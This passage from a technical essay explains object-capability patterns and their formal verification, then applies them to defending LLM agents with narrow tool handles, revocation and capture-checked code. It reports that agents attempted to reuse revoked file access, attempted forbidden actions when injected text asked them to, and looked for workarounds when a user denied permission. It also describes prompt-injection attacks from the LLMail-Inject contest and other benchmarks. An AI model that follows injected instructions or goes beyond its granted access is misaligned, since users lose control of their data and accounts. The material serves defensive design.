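Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, used another model checker, which found vulnerabilities that earlier studies had reported but not repaired. They designed new versions of the patterns and verified them "within the accuracy of our model". The same qualification applies to Murray's results, because someone has to describe each pattern in the checker's notation, and the program people run may differ from that description.

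### Why the reference graph isn't enough

Devriese and colleagues worked directly with code, in a small language based on JavaScript. One of their examples is a ticket dispenser, which looks like this in ordinary JavaScript:

```
function ticketDispenser(attacker) {
  let next = 0;
  const takeTicket = () => {
    const ticket = next;
    next = ticket + 2;
    return ticket;
  };
  attacker(takeTicket);
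  return next;
}
```

The attacker can take as many tickets as it likes, but if `ticketDispenser` returns, the result should be a non-negative even number. The definitions by Maffeis and colleagues can't establish this, because the attacker holds `takeTicket`, which refers to `next`, and the bound from the reference graph therefore allows the attacker to write anything to `next`.

Devriese and colleagues show that the definitions are too weak, so a cleverer proof wouldn't help. Suppose a language had an operation, `deepInspect`, that returned every reference a value holds. The language could still satisfy the rules about connectivity and amplification, because the attacker would get only references that the graph already counted as reachable. But `deepInspect(takeTicket)` would give the attacker direct access to `next`, which the attacker could then set to 7. A definition of a capability-safe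 language therefore has to require that an object's state be private.

Their own theorem starts from a choice of which effects are acceptable. If none of the values a piece of code starts with can cause an unacceptable effect, however the code uses them, then the code can't cause one either. The choice has to allow for what no wrapper can prevent, such as code that does nothing or combines two acceptable effects. A programmer who proves that `takeTicket` is acceptable doesn't have to examine any attacker's code.

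The definition of an acceptable function is circular, because the function's arguments may also be functions. Devriese and colleagues remove the circularity by counting steps of computation. A function is acceptable for n steps if, for every i smaller than n, arguments acceptable for i steps produce effects and results acceptable for i steps. Acceptability for n steps therefore depends only on acceptability for fewer steps.

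The proofs also distinguish the changes a guest can make from those it must tolerate. In one example, the host gives an advertisement a wrapper around one page element, and the wrapper keeps the advertisement from reaching the element's parent. Devriese and colleagues prove that a property the host set elsewhere on the page still has the same value after the advertisement's setup code runs, although the host itself may change any part of the page.

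In a third example, one untrusted component can only push values onto a shared stack and another can only pop them. The proof works because `push` accepts only constants, such as numbers and strings. Otherwise the first component could push the `push` function itself, and the second could pop it and use it. The log had to check for text for the same reason.

### One invariant, step by step

Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, developed a logic for proving such results about reusable wrappers. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified all their results. Their opening example is a read-only wrapper around one memory cell. In JavaScript notation:

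```
function makeTwo() {
  const cell = { value: 2 };
  const read = () => cell.value;
  const check = () => { assert(cell.value === 2); };
  return [check, read];
}
```

The invariant, a statement that must stay true throughout the run, is that the cell contains 2. `check` asserts this on every call. The aim is to prove that the assertion never fails, even if unknown code receives both functions.

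The proof depends on the idea of a low value, one from which no code can extract a reference to private state. Numbers are low, and a pair is low if both its parts are. A function is low if calling it with a low value can produce only low values.

1. `makeTwo` creates `cell`, so no other code refers to it yet, and it contains 2. The invariant holds at the start.
2. Neither `read` nor `check` writes to the cell. The invariant still holds after any call to them.
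3. `read` always returns 2, which is a number, so `read` is low.
4. The assertion in `check` succeeds because of the invariant. `check` returns no reference, so it is low too.
5. The pair that `makeTwo` returns is therefore low.

A general theorem, called robust safety, completes the argument. If verified code gives out only low values, none of its assertions can fail, whatever program surrounds it. The surrounding program can't contain assertions of its own, since an attacker could assert something false, or memory addresses written into its text, since that would amount to forging references.

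For read-only wrappers in general, Swasey and colleagues require that the cell's contents also be low. The original log broke this rule because `read` returned the private array.

### Sealers, caretakers and membranes

Swasey and colleagues then specified and verified three of the patterns described earlier. Each specification sets out what a programmer must check before using the pattern and what they can rely on afterwards.

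For sealing, the programmer chooses a property that every sealed value must have. In one example, a library represents a range as a pair of numbers in a sealed box and keeps the sealer private. Since the library seals only pairs whose first number is no larger than the second, any box that its unsealer opens contains a valid range, even if the box came from an attacker. The boxes are always safe to share, but the unsealer is safe to share only if everything in the boxes is low.

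A caretaker's specification includes a condition on the program's state that must hold while access is on. The owner may wrap a function only if, given low arguments, it preserves that condition and returns a low value. This makes precise what Alice has to know about Carol before she relies on a caretaker. While access is off, the owner can break the condition but must restore it before turning access back on.

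Their caretaker also uses a lock, so revocation waits for any call in progress to finish. Bob therefore can't receive an answer after revocation, whereas he could with Miller's membrane. But a wrapped call that runs forever would hold the lock and prevent revocation, and the proof doesn't rule this out because it doesn't show that calls finish.

The membrane takes two functions, one for each direction, that convert individual memory locations. Swasey and colleagues prove that if both conversions are safe, the membrane safely converts whole values, including functions that take other functions as arguments. They then build a membrane similar to Caja's. Unlike the membrane Murray checked, it has no revocation switch. For simplicity, they also don't specify that an object gets the same wrapper each time it crosses, although JavaScript membranes need this for comparisons and frozen objects to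 work.

Swasey and colleagues describe such proofs as often tedious and routine, and call for better automation before anyone applies them to realistic languages. Most later logics, including several from 2022 and 2023, deal with languages built around individual objects, while *Reasoning about External Calls* (2025) covers languages with classes. It repeats an earlier observation that capabilities make it possible to write secure programs but don't guarantee that any given program is secure. Someone still has to verify each module that calls untrusted code.

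### Where real systems differ from the models

Each proof is about a mathematical model, and it protects a user only if the real engine, libraries and page behave like the model. Many of the failures in Caja, ADsafe and SES occurred where they didn't:

- New syntax. Maffeis and colleagues modelled ECMAScript 3, which had no `import` expression. That expression later gave guests a way out of Caja.
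- Changes by the host. Their proofs identify dangerous built-in functions from the language standard, so they don't cover methods that a site adds, such as `right`.
- Faulty implementations. Caja's failure to recognise `\u0077indow` as `window` was a bug in its own code, and the Firefox and Edge bugs were in the engines. A proof about Cajita's design excludes neither.
- Exceptions. The languages that Devriese and colleagues and Swasey and colleagues used have none, so a program that goes wrong simply stops. In JavaScript a guest can catch the exception and continue. One of the 2019 escapes from realms-shim began with an error that the guest caused on purpose.
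- Limited resources. The programs in these models never run out of stack, so the proofs don't cover the attack that made Joe-E forbid code to catch such errors.

Leaks through timing are outside the models too. Murray's analysis of information flow explicitly assumes that objects influence one another only through messages.

The flaw that exposed `let` variables in SES is harder to classify. A proof would have succeeded despite the flaw if it assumed what SES's developers mistakenly believed about top-level variables, but one based on an accurate model of JavaScript's scoping rules would have failed and revealed the mistake. Maffeis and colleagues discovered the holes in ADsafe and FBJS in much the same way, when they tried to write down exactly what authority each expression carried.

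## Giving an agent narrow tool handles

JavaScript code such as Bob's runs in a language that controls which references it can hold. A language model that acts by calling tools holds no references at all. It reads text and writes text, and it can write the name of any tool, file or bank account that it has read about or guessed. What an agent can do therefore depends on how the harness treats that text. (A model that writes whole programs is in a different position, because a program's variables can hold references, an approach that *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) takes.)

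### Looking up what the model writes

A Unix program also reads its open files using something anyone could write down, a small number such as 3 called a file descriptor. The program passes the number to the kernel, which looks it up in a table of open files that it keeps for that program alone. If the table has no entry for 3, the call fails, and in another program's table 3 may mean a different file. Writing the number therefore gives no access unless the kernel has already put a file at that entry in the program's table.

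A harness can handle tool calls the same way:

```
const tools = new Map();
tools.set("read_report", () => report.read());

function callTool(name, args) {
  if (!tools.has(name)) return "no such tool";
  return tools.get(name)(...args);
}
```

A tool handle is a narrow tool or opaque identifier that the harness resolves to one particular resource. For example, the model receives a description of `read_report` and calls it by name. `callTool` then finds the matching function, which holds the real reference to the report. If the model writes `delete_report`, the lookup finds nothing. The handle's text and the lookup table together work like a capability, though the text alone is not one.

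Miller's ways of getting a reference have counterparts here. The table the harness starts with is the agent's endowment. The harness can introduce the agent to another resource by adding an entry, and it can add a handle for a file when a tool creates one. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime with similar rules for agents that write their own tools. A new tool changes what the agent can request but gives it no access to existing resources, because the runtime checks the agent's capabilities again when code touches a file or a network connection.

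That check matters because the tool list given to a model is only a description. If a harness omits `delete_report` from the description but keeps it in the table, the model can still call it if the name appears in a hostile document.

A model can also copy a handle into an email or a message to another agent. This is harmless if each agent has its own table, because the handle doesn't refer to anything in another agent's table. If agents share a table, the harness has to check who is presenting the handle.

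### Names hidden in the arguments

The lookup protects only the name of the tool. If the harness offers `read_file(path)`, the model can't forge the tool, but the path is free text, and the harness uses its own permissions to open whatever file the path names. Passing file names this way, as `cp` does, makes the harness a confused deputy. Text planted in a web page can supply the path, just as the Tymshare user supplied the name of the billing file.

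The same applies to any argument that the harness uses to find something, such as an email address, a URL or an account number. Checking the argument's format doesn't help, because an attacker's address is also valid. A reviewer therefore has to work out what each argument can designate to see how much authority the tool gives. For example, a path can designate any file the harness can open, but the number of search results to return doesn't designate anything.

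### An email assistant under attack

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a public contest built around this weakness. The contest used a simulated email assistant with a tool that took an address and the text to send. A simulated user asked the assistant to summarize recent emails or answer a question about them. Contestants could send the user one email, and they won if it caused the assistant to send the word "confirmation" to contact@contact.com. At the hardest level, they had to make the assistant send that address a profit forecast from another email.

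The 839 contestants produced 208,095 different attacks. About 29,000 of these triggered the tool, and about 3,000 also got past the defences, which included classifiers trained to recognise injections. When the organisers replayed attacks on other models, 58% succeeded against GPT-4o and 32% against a Meta model trained specifically to resist them. Newer models did better: of 500 newly generated attacks, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

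Narrowing the tool doesn't depend on the model resisting anything. Suppose the user asks the assistant to answer a thread about the budget, whose other participants are Priya and Tom. The harness can create a tool for that thread:

```
function makeReply(mailbox, thread) {
  const recipients = [...thread.participants];
  return harden((body) => {
    if (typeof body !== "string") throw TypeError("text only");
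    mailbox.send(recipients, body);
  });
}
tools.set("reply_to_budget_thread", makeReply(mailbox, thread));
```

The model can choose the words but not the recipients. The function copies the list of participants when it creates the tool, so an attacker can't join the list later by getting an address added to the thread. The recipients that injected text can reach are now easy to count:

| Tool for sending | Addresses the agent can write to |
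|---|---|
| `send_email(to, body)` | Every email address |
| `send_to_contact(contact, body)`, with 200 contacts | 200 |
| `reply_to_budget_thread(body)` | 2 |
| None | 0 |

These counts are what Miller called TA bounds, which assume that the program holding the access is hostile, so they stay the same however persuasive the attacker's email is. In the contest, the user never asked the assistant to send anything, so the right count was zero. A harness that granted tools according to the request would have defeated all 208,095 attacks. The organisers supplied the sending tool to measure attacks on it, but a commercial assistant would usually have it too, since its next user may want to send something.

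The harness should also create reply tools only for threads the user chooses. If it made one for every email the assistant read, the attacker's email would get one too, and the assistant could send the profit forecast back to the attacker.

The narrow tool also doesn't control what the message contains. An injected instruction could still make the assistant send Priya a false figure, or one she isn't supposed to see.

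### Facets, and tools that only seem read-only

Facets work for agents with little change. The harness puts `read_thread` in the table and leaves out the function that deletes threads. Semgrep gives the example of an agent that summarises quarterly reports and holds a capability to read one folder. If a report contains an instruction to delete all files and the agent tries to follow it, the server rejects the request because the agent has no capability to delete anything.

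In Semgrep's design, however, each call contains both a file path and the identifier of the capability meant to cover it, so the file's name is again separate from the right to access it. The server checks that the two match, which limits the damage to files in the folder that the capability covers. But an agent that holds capabilities for two folders can still be led to read from the wrong one.

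Some tools that look like read-only facets can also send data out. When a model calls `fetch_page(url)`, the server receives the URL, and the model can write a secret into it. To prevent this, the harness could offer handles for particular pages, or let the model follow only links that the user has supplied.

### Access that ends with the task

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, applies the caretaker to coding agents with a program called PORTICO, which sits between the model and its tools. In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program:

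1. The agent starts with access to `src/api.py`, its test file and the command that runs the tests.
2. It finds that it also needs `src/serialization.py` and asks for access.
3. A contract written before the task lists that file as one the agent may request, so PORTICO creates handles for reading and writing it, with identifiers such as `g0001:r1`.
4. The agent edits the file through those handles.
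5. The tests pass, and PORTICO removes the handles from the agent's tools.
6. If the agent writes `g0001:r1` again, PORTICO rejects it.

After revocation, the file's name and contents stay in the model's context, but the name is useless unless a tool accepts it. PORTICO therefore accepts a path only as a request for access or if it matches a handle that still works. PORTICO also ends access based on events such as the result of a test it has run, and ignores any statement by the model that a subtask is complete, since an attacker's text could have prompted it.

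Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants but never withdrew them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after its access should have ended, and in six other cases it tried to write to one. PORTICO blocked every attempt, and the other version allowed them all. These tests confirm that revocation works as designed, but they don't show how often agents misuse leftover access in ordinary work.

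### A membrane with nothing to wrap

Tools return nearly everything to a model as strings, which a JavaScript membrane lets through unchanged. If the harness put an ordinary membrane around a mailbox but gave the model the contents as text, the membrane would have nothing to wrap. An address in that text is only data until the model can pass it to `send_email`, when it becomes a way to reach someone.

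The harness can restore the membrane by replacing names with handles before it turns a result into text:

```
From the mail server:  { from: "priya@corp.example", subject: "Budget" }
To the model:          { from: "person_1", subject: "Budget" }
```

The harness records the handle `person_1` and Priya's address in a table, as a JavaScript membrane does with an object and its wrapper. When the model calls `send_to(person_1, body)`, the harness looks up the address and passes it to the mail server. If Priya appears in another email, the harness can reuse `person_1` to indicate that both emails came from the same person. Deleting the table revokes all the handles at once.

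Replacement will miss some names, because no pattern can catch every spelling a person might use in the body of an email, such as "priya at corp dot example". A missed address does no harm if the tools accept only handles, since they will reject it. This rejection provides the security, while replacement lets the model still do its job.

Like any membrane, this one doesn't attenuate authority by itself. If the harness turns every sender into a handle that `send_to` accepts, the agent can write to an attacker who has messaged the user. The harness therefore has to record what each handle permits. For example, `person_4` might identify the sender of a message without letting the agent write to that person.

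### What agent frameworks do by default

Many developers build agents on a framework, which supplies the code that looks up and runs tool calls. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. The aim was to find out whether anything in each codebase checks the actual values in a tool call before the call takes effect, and blocks the call if the check fails.

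All three limit which tools an agent can call, and none checks the values by default:

- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name and run it with the arguments the model wrote. Developers can add a step in which a person approves the call.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then passes it the model's arguments. It too leaves human approval to whoever writes the tool.
- The Stripe toolkit restricts which kinds of action an agent may take, and the developer can restrict the account key it uses. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other details that the model supplies.

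Mellafe Zuvic calls the restriction on tools a "capability gate". In Miller's sense, though, a tool that accepts any account number is a very broad capability, because it covers every account. The audit therefore shows that the frameworks leave developers to narrow their tools, not that capabilities fail.

To demonstrate the consequences, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a LangChain tool that changes which account receives a simulated shop's money. The test used a fixed tool call in place of a model's output, and the call named `acct_ATTACKER_999` as the new account. LangChain ran the tool and changed the account. A similar test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

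The same call failed when it went through ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote. ScopeGate compares each call with a policy that lists the permitted tools, the permitted values for sensitive arguments and the largest permitted payment. The only permitted account was `acct_MERCHANT_001`. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 calls in a set designed to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and kept trying for 40 rounds. It allowed all ten legitimate calls tested. An early version let through a payment whose amount was `NaN`, the value JavaScript and Python use for "not a number", because a simple comparison with the limit didn't catch it.

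A test that uses a fixed tool call shows how a framework handles a bad request, but it doesn't measure how often models make one. For that frequency, Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models in a sandbox, where injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 leading models in 19%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the leading models, never attempted it. The figures for ScopeGate come from its author's own tests, and a broader range of attacks might expose gaps in it.

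ScopeGate's list of accounts is an access list for arguments. A harness could get the same result by offering a tool that pays only into `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so there would be no account to check. The payment limit is harder to replace, because an amount doesn't name anything but can still do harm. A harness could follow Joe-E's `Purse` and give the agent a purse that contains only the money it may spend. *ToolFence* (2026) describes another monitor that checks sensitive arguments as well as tool names.

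### SecureClaw's opaque handles

Some agents have to move data that they don't need to read. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, give the example of an agent that forwards an invoice for approval:

1. A trusted program, the gateway, fetches the invoice and stores it. The model gets an identifier, `INV_42`, and a short summary with the supplier, the amount and the due date.
2. The model proposes sending `INV_42` to approver@corp.com.
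3. The gateway adds the user and session to the request, and a policy engine approves or refuses that exact request.
4. Another trusted program, the executor, checks that nothing has changed since the approval. It then replaces `INV_42` with the real invoice and sends it.

`INV_42` stands for data that only the trusted programs can read. In practice, the identifier is a long random-looking string. The gateway's records tie it to one user, one session, an expiry time and a list of places where the data may go, so copying it into a message to another agent reveals nothing.

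Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on AgentLeak, a set of tasks that checks whether groups of agents leak private data. Data leaked in 94% of the 496 attack scenarios without a defence and in 3.2% with SecureClaw. Leaks through messages between agents fell from 93% to 0.2%, and leaks through shared memory from 52% to zero.

SecureClaw combines two mechanisms, so they also ran 24 attacked scenarios with each one switched off:

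| | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Handles and executor | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Handles only | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Executor only | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Neither | 6 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The sample is small, but the results fit the design. Handles keep the data away from the model, and checking the model's actions afterwards can't undo a leak that has already happened inside the system. The executor's role is to stop unauthorised actions.

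The summaries weaken the protection. Ma and Schmid made 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one secret and compared the summaries. The summaries differed in 35 pairs, so a model could have told the secrets apart. They replaced email addresses and web links with tokens but included the first 512 characters of free text. SecureClaw also protects only fields that somebody has marked as sensitive. When the experimenters left 1% of those fields unmarked at random, protected data leaked in 18 of the 496 scenarios, and at 20% it leaked in 85. Marking too many fields did little harm, so it is safer to mark too many than too few.

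SecureClaw was compared with two other systems, Progent and CaMeL, on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which injected text is meant to make an agent take harmful actions. Progent applies rules to tools and their arguments, and CaMeL runs the agent's plan in an interpreter that controls where data can go.

| | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.5% | 70.1% |
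| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |

Ma and Schmid had to adapt Progent and CaMeL for their test, and all these runs used GPT-4o mini, so the systems might compare differently elsewhere. Four of the 629 attacks on SecureClaw succeeded. In three, the agent took a permitted kind of action towards a person or account that the attacker had chosen, and in the fourth it changed the wrong document. The first three exploited the way SecureClaw sets recipients. It uses handles for data but lets the model propose any recipient, then checks that proposal against a policy.

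Converting tokens back to real values at the membrane affects how useful the agent is. SecureClaw's summaries replace an email address with a token such as `EMAIL_REF_3`, and trusted code restores the address when the model uses the token in a tool call. In separate runs, the agent completed 55 of 97 ordinary tasks with this step and 45 without it. Some of the gain may come from scoring, because the benchmark checks for the original address.

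### Choosing grants before the task is known

To make a narrow tool, somebody has to decide what the agent will need. The user's request is enough to decide this when the task is a reply to Priya. But a request to fix a bug doesn't identify the files that contain it, so Miller's objection to sandboxes, that nobody knows the right list in advance, fully applies.

Santos-Grueiro measured how limiting an agent's access affects task completion, using 37 coding tasks, many of which needed files outside the obvious set, and running each task five times. The agent completed 97% of runs with broad access, 21% with only the access granted at the start, and 87% when it could ask for more. In the runs where it could ask for more, it never went outside the contract, but this result is less informative than it looks because PORTICO used the same contract to decide what to block as the scorer used to count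 violations.

Requests solve only part of the problem, because someone still has to foresee what the agent will ask for and list it in the contract, as happened with `src/serialization.py`. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long such contracts take to write. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes a similar complaint about sandboxes for its coding agent, Claude Code, because each new capability needs configuring. Ending access early can also make the agent fail. In one set of 42 runs on real software projects, the agent succeeded in 31 with revocation and in all 42 without it. Some contracts had withdrawn access too soon, and sometimes the model failed to ask for it again.

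A model can read the task, so it can help choose the grants. In Semgrep's proposal, the agent asks for the capabilities it needs, and the server issues those its policy allows. But an agent that has read a hostile document may ask for what the attacker wants. PORTICO addresses this by letting a request select only a grant that the contract already contains. Mellafe Zuvic is stricter and requires that no part of the policy come from a model at any stage. This keeps the policy safe from injected text but fixes it for the whole conversation, so a user who wants to pay somebody new has to wait for the operator to add an account.

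### When users approve everything

The remaining option is to ask the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic thinks it suggests habit. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

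*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever that script contains.

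In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

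| | Out-of-task actions approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|
| User decides every action | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Model refers doubtful actions to the user | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| User sets rules in advance | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The model that reviewed actions for the second group referred all seven out-of-task actions to the users, who then approved nearly half of them. People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was working. Their higher approval rate doesn't prove that writing rules made them less careful, because they saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask", and Yan recruited some of them after the random assignment had ended. Participants also didn't risk their own money or messages. But even the most cautious group approved two in five actions that nobody had requested.

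*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for an alternative when a user denies permission, and that they can go beyond the task without exceeding their permissions. With narrow handles, any alternative must use a handle the agent already holds, so a reviewer can at least list the alternatives.

With a powerbox, the user chooses the resource instead of approving one the model has chosen, as in an approval prompt. If an assistant needs to send an email, for example, the harness could open the user's address book and let the user pick the recipient, so contact@contact.com would never appear on the screen as a suggestion. Yan's study didn't test this arrangement, and it doesn't suit an agent that works for hours while its user is away.

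Zhang's Agent libOS also limits the damage, by requiring a capability and, where the policy calls for it, human approval. Approval can't make up for a missing capability, so a user who approves every prompt can't give the agent more than the harness had already made available.

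## Agents that act by writing capability-safe code

When a model calls tools one at a time, it has to refer to everything in text, and the harness needs a table to turn that text back into references. If the model writes a program instead, the programming language can do this job. Suppose the harness runs the following program in an environment where `mailbox` refers to the user's mailbox:

```
const thread = mailbox.newest();
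if (thread.subject() === "Budget") {
  thread.reply("Thanks, I have the figures.");
}
```

The model has written only text, but when the program runs, `thread` holds a real reference to one email thread, and the program can reply without an address passing through the model. The model also can't reach another user's mailbox by inventing a name for it, because the language looks up each name among the variables that the harness supplied, and an invented name refers to nothing.

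A model that writes code is in the same position as a plug-in's author. E's loader, Caja and compartments all run untrusted code with a fixed set of references, and a harness can run the model's code the same way. This also restores the patterns that text-only tool calls weaken. The program can put a caretaker in front of `thread` or pass a helper function only one facet of it, and a membrane around the mailbox can wrap the objects that pass through it. These patterns stop applying to anything the program prints for the model to read, because the printed output is text.

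An attacker's email can still influence the program the model writes, so the harness's designers have to assume that the program may misuse any reference it receives.

### A read-only directory in Endo

The Endo project, which maintains SES, demonstrated this approach in 2026 with an agent called the Familiar. The agent starts with access to one document. It then receives a directory and writes a program that yields a read-only view of it. In Hardened JavaScript, such a program could look like this:

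```
const readOnly = (dir) => harden({
  list: () => dir.list(),
  readText: (name) => dir.readText(name),
  openFolder: (name) => readOnly(dir.openFolder(name))
});
readOnly(directory);
```

This is a filtering forwarder like the one that gave Bob's helper the ten latest log entries, except that a model writes it. The last method is the easiest to get wrong. If it returned `dir.openFolder(name)` unwrapped, anyone with the read-only view could write to every subfolder. But if the program holds only the directory, even a badly written wrapper can't expose anything else.

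Kowal's *Create Endo AI Agent Capp* describes a design for an agent that runs on the same platform, in a separate worker with no user interface. The agent can exchange messages with the user, ask for capabilities, and save the ones it gets under names of its own. When the model writes code, the application shows the user a request to evaluate it. Showing this request probably adds little protection, because people readily approve permission prompts and a program is harder to judge than a file name. The user's choice of which directory to hand over matters more, because it limits every program the agent writes afterwards.

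The Familiar is a demonstration without measurements. It shows that an agent can write this kind of wrapper, but not how often the agent writes one correctly or how well the arrangement withstands an attacker.

### Types that list what a function holds

A closure's variables can't be seen from outside, so a reviewer has to read the `readOnly` object's code to find out what it can reach. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, first released in March 2026, presents TACIT, a system in which a compiler works this out before the program runs. Martin Odersky, who created Scala, developed TACIT with four colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL. The conference version is Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities*.

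TACIT is a server that an existing agent can use as a tool:

1. The agent sends the server a piece of Scala code.
2. The Scala compiler checks the code. If it finds an error, the agent gets the error message and can try again.
3. If the code passes, the server runs it. The code can affect files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library.
4. The server returns the output to the agent.

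The check relies on an experimental feature of Scala called capture checking. Suppose `f` is a file that the program may write to. The function `(s: String) => f.write(s)` takes a string and writes it to the file. Capture checking gives this function the type

```
String ->{f} Unit
```

where `Unit` means that the function returns nothing of interest. The braces contain the capture set, which lists the capabilities the function may hold. The set can include too much but never too little. A function of type `String -> Unit`, with no braces, is pure, which means that it holds no capabilities and so can't write to a file, print or contact a server.

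Capture sets follow capabilities through wrappers. If `lg` is a logger that writes to the file `out`, its type is `Logger^{out}`. For any type `A`, the compiler then applies this ordering, in which a value of each type can stand in for a value of any type to its right:

```
A  <:  A^{lg}  <:  A^{lg, out}  <:  A^
```

The last type, `A^`, allows any capabilities. The logger therefore cannot be passed to code that expects a pure value, but a pure value can be passed to code that accepts `A^`.

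A capture set resembles the bound that Miller called TA, because it doesn't depend on what the function does with the capabilities it holds. A read-only wrapper around `f` and a wrapper that writes to `f` both have `f` in their capture sets. The wrapper's methods determine what its holder can do, so somebody still has to check them.

These types would be useless if code could remove a capability from its own type. TACIT therefore restricts agents to a subset of Scala, called safe mode, that forbids features such as unchecked type conversions and reflection. As in Joe-E, exceptions can't carry capabilities. Trusted library code may use the forbidden features if its author marks it as safe, and the author is then responsible for ensuring that it is.

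### Access that ends with its block

TACIT gives out access for the length of one block of code. This program, from *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, tries to keep access for longer:

```
val bad = requestFileSystem("/data"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("secret.txt").read()
bad()
```

`requestFileSystem` creates a capability, `fs`, for the directory `/data` and passes it to the indented block. The block returns a function that would read the file only after the access should have ended.

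The function's type is `() ->{fs} String`. `requestFileSystem` returns whatever the block returns, so `bad` would need that type too. But `fs` exists only inside the block and can't be used in a type outside it, so the compiler rejects the program. It would also reject an attempt to save `fs` in a list or an outside variable. In one of the experiments, the compiler stopped an agent from returning a list of file objects from a block for the same reason.

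No caretaker is needed here, because no reference outlasts the block. As with every form of revocation, text that the program read inside the block can still leave it. A block is less flexible than a caretaker, whose owner can withdraw access at any moment. Access under TACIT lasts until the block finishes, so a block that loops forever keeps its access. According to Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the project's documentation, the server has an optional time limit, but a calculation that never checks for interruption will keep running in the background after the limit.

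### Secrets that only pure functions can use

Suppose a coding agent is allowed to read a project's files and uses a model that another company runs in the cloud. If the agent reads a file of passwords, the contents go to the model as part of the conversation. A sandbox doesn't prevent this leak, because it permits both reading the file and contacting the model.

TACIT prevents it with a wrapper called `Classified`. The operator marks paths as secret, and the library returns the contents of those files only inside the wrapper. The wrapper's main method, `map`, accepts only pure functions, applies them to the contents and wraps the result.

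The compiler accepts this program, adapted from TACIT's documentation:

```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val doc = readClassified("secrets/contract-v2.txt")
  val tidy = doc.map(_.trim)
  val summary = chat("Summarize the following document:", tidy)
  writeClassified("secrets/summary.txt", summary)
}
```

The function `_.trim` removes spaces from the ends of the text and uses no capability. `chat` sends the text to a second, trusted model, and `summary` stays in the wrapper.

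The compiler would reject the next program, which shortens one that an agent wrote in the experiments reported in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*:

```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val token = readClassified("secrets/github.txt")
  token.map { t => println(t) }
}
```

1. Anything the program prints goes back to the agent's model, so TACIT's library makes printing require a capability.
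2. The function inside `map` prints, so the compiler puts that capability in the function's capture set.
3. `map` requires an empty capture set.
4. The compiler reports that the capability "cannot flow into capture set {}", and the program never runs.

A function inside `map` can't get around this by calling `requestFileSystem` to open another file, because that call requires the same capability as printing.

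If a program prints a wrapped value, the agent sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user can see the real text through a separate output. The value stays wrapped across requests, so if the user later asks how long the summary is, the agent can write `summary.map(_.length)` and show the user the answer without learning it. A sealed box would also hide the summary, but the agent couldn't compute anything from it.

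The agent's model can't read the secrets, so any task that requires understanding them depends on the second model. Odersky and colleagues assume this second model is trustworthy and typically runs on the user's own machines. It has no tools, and the harness has to ensure that it keeps nothing from one document while working on another. A sentence planted in a contract could still lead the second model to write a false summary, which the user might believe. An organisation that can't run a strong model itself may have to accept worse summaries.

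### Who decides what a program may request

The model writes the path in `requestFileSystem("/project")`, as well as the host names and commands that a program lists when it requests network access or permission to run other software. The types control how access spreads within a program, but something else has to limit what the program can request.

According to Glama, TACIT's operator can list the permitted folders, commands and hosts, and file access stays within the server's working directory by default. If the operator sets no list of hosts, only the program's own list applies, so a program influenced by an attacker could include the attacker's server.

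This matters more in later versions of TACIT, which let a program send a classified value to a permitted host. That is useful when an agent needs to log in to a service with a password it can't read. But if the operator hasn't set a list of permitted hosts, the documented rules appear to let a program send the password to an attacker's server without breaking any type rule. The library that Odersky and colleagues describe in their paper had no such functions, so their tests don't cover this route.

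Glama also warns that `Classified` protects confidentiality but not integrity. A program can wrap any text in `Classified` and write it to a secret file. For example, it could add an attacker's key to `.ssh/authorized_keys`, which determines who can log in to the machine. Operators can prevent this by making secret files read-only, but TACIT allows such writes by default.

### A test for leaks

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues built a sample software project with a folder of passwords, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate requests with each of ten injected texts, for a total of 120 trials. The requests ranged from listing the features of a web application to summarising a confidential report. Some of the injected texts were disguised as system instructions or as errors that the agent could fix only by revealing a password. Others contained ready-made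 Scala code for reading the secrets.

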